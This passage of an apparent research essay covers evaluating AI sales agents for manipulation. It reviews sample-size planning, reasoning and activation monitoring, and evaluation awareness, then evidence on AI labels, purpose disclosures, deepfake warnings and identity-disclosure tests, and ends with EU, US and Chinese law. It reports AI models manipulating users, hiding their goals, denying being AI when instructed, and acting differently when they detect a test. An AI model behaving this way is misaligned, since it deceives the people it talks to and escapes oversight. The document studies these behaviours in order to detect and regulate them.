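3. **Get consent and record people's aims.** Participants learn that they will deal with an AI and that the researchers will explain the full purpose only at the end. They say what they want from a phone contract and how much they would like to pay. A specific warning about false claims would put them on their guard, so an ethics committee has to approve leaving it out.
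4. **Hold several sessions.** Participants come back twice, a week apart, and hear new claims each time. An agent may become more influential as people get used to it, and a single session would not show this.
5. **Measure the outcomes.** Participants judge each claim, choose a contract and decide how much of a real bonus to spend on extras. They also say whether they felt manipulated, so that the researchers can compare the feeling with the measured effect.
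6. **Follow up and debrief.** The researchers repeat the questions a month later, then identify every false claim and explain the agent's goal. Waiting is easier to justify because nobody can sign up to an invented contract. If the claims were about a real product, the researchers should correct them at once and use the follow-up to check that the corrections worked. In Google's experiments, participants had to pass a quiz on the debriefing.

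The researchers would then repeat the evaluation with live conversations, giving the agent the same instructions the company plans to use in its shops. As in lie-detection experiments, they should report accuracy separately for true and false claims, because an avatar that makes people more trusting can leave overall accuracy unchanged.

### How many judgments the evaluation needs

If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct judgments in two groups, each group needs about this many independent judgments:

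n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 54% accuracy from 50%:

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.2484 + 0.25) / 0.04² ≈ 2,450

At 12 judgments each, that would be about 204 people per group. But one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than answers from 12 different people. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.55, and each group needs about 316 people. The seven versions would then need about 2,200 people, plus a control group.

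The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Difference to detect | Independent judgments per group |
|---|---|
| 54% and 53% | 39,000 |
| 54% and 50% | 2,450 |
| 78% and 53% | 53 |

The first row is roughly the loss of accuracy to expect if an avatar hides every visible sign of lying, and few companies could afford to measure it. The last row uses the earlier illustration in which people believed 53% of an average avatar's lies and 78% of the lies told by the most convincing of 100. An evaluation of ordinary size would easily detect an effect that large, but it would need several avatars and many claims, because judgments of one face, however many, would only show how people react to that face.

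A small study can also make an agent look safer than it is. With 200 judgments per group, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a company could find "no significant difference" even if its avatar made people much less accurate. The company should decide beforehand how large an effect it would accept, and pass the avatar only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit.

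### Inspecting the machine

An evaluator can also examine parts of an AI agent that nobody can examine in a salesman, most simply its instructions. People in the petition experiments could not see that the AI had been told to hide its purpose, but anyone with access to its instructions could have read this. Harmless instructions don't rule out manipulation, though, because Gemini 3 Pro sometimes used manipulative tactics without being told to.

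Some of an agent's behavior comes from training, so evaluators should ask what the developer rewarded. They can also run the same agent hundreds of times with customers who differ only in age or income to see whether it treats them differently.

Evaluators can use logs of real conversations to check an agent's claims against the facts, but subtler tactics are harder to flag. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, asked AI models to spot assistants that had been instructed to steer users towards bad decisions. The models missed 73% of these assistants when answering yes or no, and 20% when they gave a score from 0 to 10 and the researchers set a low threshold for flagging. Assistants that planned ahead got lower manipulation scores, yet more simulated users followed their suggestions. This was a small hackathon project without human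 users, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Evaluators can check that reasoning for signs of a hidden plan, but this check is becoming less dependable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

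Researchers are therefore trying to read models' internal activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe another model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, in words (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). A third model then tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The closer it gets, the more information the description must contain. These descriptions sometimes mention a user's gender or occupation when the model could have inferred it from the conversation, so they might show that a sales agent has profiled a customer.

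However, the training rewards recovering the numbers accurately and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main examples with other methods.

Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to explain models completely to work that can improve safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025. Anthropic already uses tools that turn internal activity into text to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

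A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An agent that recognised the phone-contract evaluation might be more honest there than in a shop, so the company should keep checking the agent's claims and customers' choices after launch.

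Even perfect access to a model's internal activity would not reveal every falsehood. An agent whose instructions contain the wrong exit fee will, like a misinformed salesperson, repeat it without any sign of deceit, so an evaluator would have to check the fee against the contract.

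## What disclosure can and cannot do

An evaluator can compare an agent's claims with the contract before the agent reaches a shop. The customer in the shop usually knows much less, and disclosure rules make the company tell them more. An identity disclosure tells people that the speaker is an AI, which they often can't work out, as Yan and colleagues found in their group chats.

A purpose disclosure tells people whom the agent serves and what it is trying to achieve. People judge statements much better when they know what the speaker stands to gain, and an obvious motive is one of the triggers that make them consider whether the speaker is lying. A tailoring disclosure tells people that the agent has adapted its manner or message to them. They are otherwise unlikely to notice, because each person sees only their own version of the conversation.

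A phone shop's avatar could disclose that it is an AI, that the shop earns more from the longer contract, and that it is choosing its words partly based on the customer's expression. Most disclosure laws require only the first.

### Labels that identify an AI

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this increase by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

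*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether labelling a chatbot as AI changes how much it persuades people. In the study, 1,500 British adults chatted with an AI that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The chatbot moved this group's opinions by 13.1 points and the unlabelled group's by 12.6. The results ruled out a labelling effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. In the labelled group, 97.8% remembered the label.

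Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label told people nothing new, since 98 to 99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. That can't explain the earlier result from Gallegos and colleagues, where only 31% of readers who saw no label thought an AI had written the message. Their label did inform many of the people who saw it, but it still made no difference. People weighing an argument don't seem to care much whether it came from a machine.

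Some older studies did find a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when the label named an AI author. But people may rate an argument poorly and still be persuaded by it. The survey also cites experiments in which the penalty was minimal when the message suited the reader's personality. If that is right, a label will reduce persuasion least when an agent tailors what it says.

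An identity label can still help with other decisions. Someone who learns that the sympathetic voice on the phone is a machine may decide not to tell it about their debts, even if they find its arguments as convincing as before.

### Telling people the purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group saw the same label, but the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, which named the policy it would argue for and told it to persuade with facts and evidence while hiding that goal. The chatbot moved this group's opinions by 6.3 points, about half as much as the other groups'. People in this group argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group and did not leave early.

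This is strong evidence that a purpose disclosure can weaken persuasion. It doesn't show that disclosure improves judgment, because the researchers measured how far opinions moved and not whether people became better at telling the chatbot's true claims from its false ones. If most of the claims were true, the disclosure may have led some participants to learn less.

Announcing an intention to persuade doesn't always have this effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. When the researchers told participants that it would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points, an estimated 1.8 points less than with the standard version (95% credible interval from 6.1 less to 2.5 more). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card revealed that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal, so perhaps people object to concealment more than to persuasion. But they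 tested the card only as a whole, so they can't say which part mattered.

A one-word label may also be too little disclosure. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a realistic shopping task in which an AI promoted sponsored products. Fewer than one person in four noticed the steering, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the steering.

Disclosure of an avatar's purpose depends on what the company chooses to report, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want this disclosure to be binding and open to audit. Even an honest company could leave out the most important fact. It might report that its avatar was instructed only to help customers, without mentioning that it tried 100 avatars and kept the one that sold the most.

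### Warnings about deepfakes

Video can influence people even when they know it is fake. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a one-minute film in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admits in a bar to taking a bribe. They also made a deepfake version with another actor's face. Some viewers first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. The table shows how many viewers in the second experiment thought Carter was guilty because of what they saw.

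| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

Among viewers who heard only background noise in place of the confession, the figure was 10.4%. The specific warning therefore helped a good deal, but nearly half of those who read it still relied on the deepfake. Among people who saw either warning and accepted that the video was fake, 44.7% still relied on it.

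Carter doesn't exist, however, so viewers may have treated the video as part of a story, as someone watching a crime film accepts that a character is guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this problem, which also affects *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026). That paper reports two larger experiments, with 1,250 people each, in which a deepfake witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. Even a specific warning combined with information that the witness had fraud convictions removed only about half of the video's effect.

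An experiment with real politicians avoids this objection. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes research led by Michael Hameleers with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. One deepfake made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. Most viewers found the deepfakes hard to believe but thought less of the politicians anyway. A fact-check lowered belief further but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

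These warnings were easier to act on than a label on an avatar would be. A confession has no value as evidence if the person never made it, so viewers had a good reason to ignore it. But a customer who learns that an avatar's face is synthetic still doesn't know whether the exit fee it quotes is correct.

### Warnings during the conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings that appear at the moment of manipulation. Their browser tool, a cartoon dog, monitors a conversation with an AI and warns the user when it detects a manipulative tactic. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI scripted to use such tactics. People followed the AI's manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time without the tool and 53.7% of the time with brief warnings as the tactics appeared.

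The figure for people who had to type a response to each warning was 63.0%, not significantly different from the figure without the tool. Teaching people about the tactics beforehand produced no significant improvement either. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't reliably rank the versions.

The warnings worked, although the warned groups reported being no more aware of manipulation than the others. Participants could flag replies they thought manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. Across all groups, people flagged 4.0% of the replies that flattered them or agreed too readily, and followed the advice in such replies 77.0% of the time.

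A more detailed warning produced a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask an AI for advice. The AI had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering people who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. For about half the participants, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked each manipulative reply, and users could click to see the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. Participants with this tool moved their beliefs 3.3 points towards the AI's goal, compared with 15.3 points for those without it.

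That result shows what warnings could achieve if they were always right. The researchers had the AI choose its tactic before it wrote each reply, and the tool read that choice. When another AI model had to recognise tactics from the text alone, its agreement with human annotators was barely above chance, between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two annotators agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as manipulation.

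If manipulative replies are rare, most warnings from an imperfect detector will be false, just as most people flagged by officers watching airport passengers would be innocent. Every agent in Smith and colleagues' experiment was manipulative, so the experiment can't show how much good advice people would reject because of false warnings.

Both tools worked in text chats, where a tag can appear under a sentence without interrupting the conversation. A spoken conversation has nowhere to put a tag, and a warning played in the customer's ear would compete with the agent's voice. A robot in a shop also has no browser to add the tool to.

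### The cost to honest speakers

Some warnings make people more suspicious without making them better judges. In *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed Canadian adults short videos about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to create either political disinformation or art. Viewers then called more news items false but became no better at telling genuine news from fake.

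In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, the general warning similarly lowered belief in Carter's guilt among viewers who saw a real confession, from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to 3. Belief fell further among those who saw the deepfake, from 2.14 to 0.73, which would suggest that the warning somewhat improved viewers' judgment. But the groups had about 40 people each, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant.

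Calling a real video fake did more harm, as the table above shows. People facing a true accusation can exploit this by claiming that the evidence against them is a deepfake.

Purpose disclosures may also hurt honest speakers. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. The plain AI label had neither effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments might also want to use chatbots to inform people. A health agency that openly says it wants people to get vaccinated could lose some influence, even if everything its chatbot says is true.

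How serious this problem is depends on whether people withdraw trust from the right agents. To find out, researchers could assign people to agents that work for either the buyer or the seller, tell half of each group whom their agent works for, and see whether disclosure improves their choices.

### Whether AI systems admit what they are

Companies can leave out on-screen AI labels, and phone calls have no screen to show them on. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that models say they are AI whenever a user asks directly. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Under the proposal, a model could still play a character and answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", but it could not answer yes to "Are you a human?"

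They asked six models 20 versions of the question under 35 sets of instructions, ten times each, for 7,000 answers per model. They counted an evasive answer as a failure. The table summarises the results for text.

| What the instructions told the model | How often it said it was an AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Nearly 100% for most models |
| Play a person, such as a 20-year-old called Jane | Under 50% for most models |
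| Play the person and never break character | Lower still |
| Play the person and never admit to being an AI | Under 1.5% for every model |

Adding the rule "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the last kind of instructions raised the figure, but it stayed below 25%. The researchers also asked two models the questions aloud. GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often in speech than in text, while results for EVI, a model from the voice company Hume, were mixed. EVI was also the exception in the first row of the table.

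GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are old models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Each conversation also included only one question, in English. Still, the results show that a model that is honest by default can stop being honest because of a single sentence in its instructions. The paper suggests training models to treat honesty about their identity as a rule that a company's instructions can't override.

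The main objection, which Gausen and colleagues accept, is that people who suspect nothing don't ask whether they are talking to an AI. They give the example of criminals who clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom. A parent who hears their child crying is unlikely to ask. If one victim in ten asks and the model always answers honestly, the other nine learn nothing. Gausen and colleagues reply that criminals would at least have to risk being exposed by a victim who asks, or work harder to suppress the honest answer. At present, though, suppressing it takes one line of instructions.

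Honest systems could make the remaining dishonest ones more convincing. Suppose 50 of 100 callers are AI systems, and all 100 say they are human. The claim is worthless to listeners because it is false half the time. If 45 of the systems start to answer honestly, only five of the remaining 55 claims are false. Listeners would then have good reason to believe the claim, even from the five systems still lying, which would probably belong to the people with the most to hide.

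### The law in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The rule does not apply where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (Eduverse, *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*). According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the European Commission's guidelines apply the rule to voice assistants, avatars, humanoid robots and companion devices. People must get the information by their first interaction with the system.

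The exception mostly removes labels that would tell people nothing. The law firm Covington reports that under a draft of the guidelines, computer-controlled characters in video games may count as obviously artificial, while robotic pets, avatars in immersive environments and helpdesk chatbots may not. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) presents the rules as a way to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. The rules should reduce deception about identity, but the experiments on labels give little reason to expect less manipulation.

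Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Under the same article, companies that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a tailoring disclosure, but it covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't apply to an agent that detects annoyance in typed words. It also doesn't require the company to say what the agent does with the information.

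Article 5 has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025, whatever form the AI takes. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability. It applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. If an avatar tricked 100,000 customers into overpaying by £30 each, no single customer would lose much, but together they would lose £3 million. The article also counts harm to groups, so a regulator could try to argue that the harm should be judged by the total loss.

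Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. They added new prohibited practices and delayed the rules for high-risk systems, but did not delay the identity rule.

Neither article requires an agent to disclose its purpose, but other EU laws come closer. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 treats hiding commercial intent as misleading if it leads consumers to buy something they otherwise wouldn't. The EU's rules on political advertising require adverts to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data for targeting, to explain the main criteria. Those rules don't govern chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose them as a model.

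American laws are narrower. California's 2018 bot law forbids using an online bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A bot that clearly discloses what it is doesn't break this law. California's 2025 companion chatbot law requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and reminders every three hours for users the company knows are minors. New York's companion law requires a notice to all users at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Both companion laws exempt customer-service systems, so they usually wouldn't cover a shop's avatar.

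China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft required services to tell users they were dealing with an AI and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. It also banned using emotional traps to lead people into unreasonable decisions.

| Law | Voice, avatars and robots | Disclosure of purpose |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | All three | Not required |
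| EU AI Act, Article 5 | All three | Not required, but bans some manipulation |
| California's bot law | Online accounts only, so most robots and phone calls fall outside it | Not required |
| California's companion law | Companions in any form, but not simple smart speakers | Not required |
| New York's companion law | Companions in any form, with a spoken or written notice | Not required |
| China's draft rules | Voice and avatars, with robots not mentioned by name | Not required, but bans some manipulation |

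### Stronger measures

Lawmakers can also restrict what an agent does, so that protection depends less on what customers notice. They could ban particular tactics, such as false deadlines or appeals to guilt, but these tactics may not be what makes an AI persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, telling the AI to argue without evidence was the only change that clearly weakened its effect, while roughly halving the length of its replies made no detectable difference. An agent that obeyed the ban could still persuade people with a long list of claims. A law that made companies liable for false claims would address the most effective method directly without restricting honest arguments.

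A limit on real-time emotional tailoring would target the feedback loop that Rosenberg fears. The AI Act already bans most uses of emotion recognition at work and in schools, but not in shops. A complete ban would also stop an agent from slowing down when a customer looks confused. A narrower rule could let the agent use a customer's expression to explain things better but not to choose a sales argument. Inspectors could test compliance by showing the agent the same customer with different expressions and comparing what it recommends. There is still little evidence that reading faces makes an agent more persuasive, so this rule would mainly be a precaution.

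Companies could also owe users a duty of loyalty, as some professional advisers do to their clients. Their agents would then have to recommend a £190 phone to a customer who wanted one for under £200, even if the shop earned more from a £600 model. Disclosure can't replace this duty. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's bias felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Ordinary shop assistants don't owe customers this duty, so it would be odd to demand it of every sales avatar. The case is stronger for an agent that presents itself as an adviser or a friend, because people have more reason to rely on it. A regulator would need records of conversations to enforce the duty.

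Independent verification works even against criminals who ignore the law. A customer can hang up and call the bank on the number printed on their card, and a family can agree on a password in case someone clones a relative's voice. Both checks work now, without anyone having to judge the voice, provided that people use them before they pay. Machine-readable marks might eventually let a phone warn its owner about a synthetic caller, but Gausen and colleagues describe detection in live audio as an unsolved problem, and criminals can use software that adds no marks.
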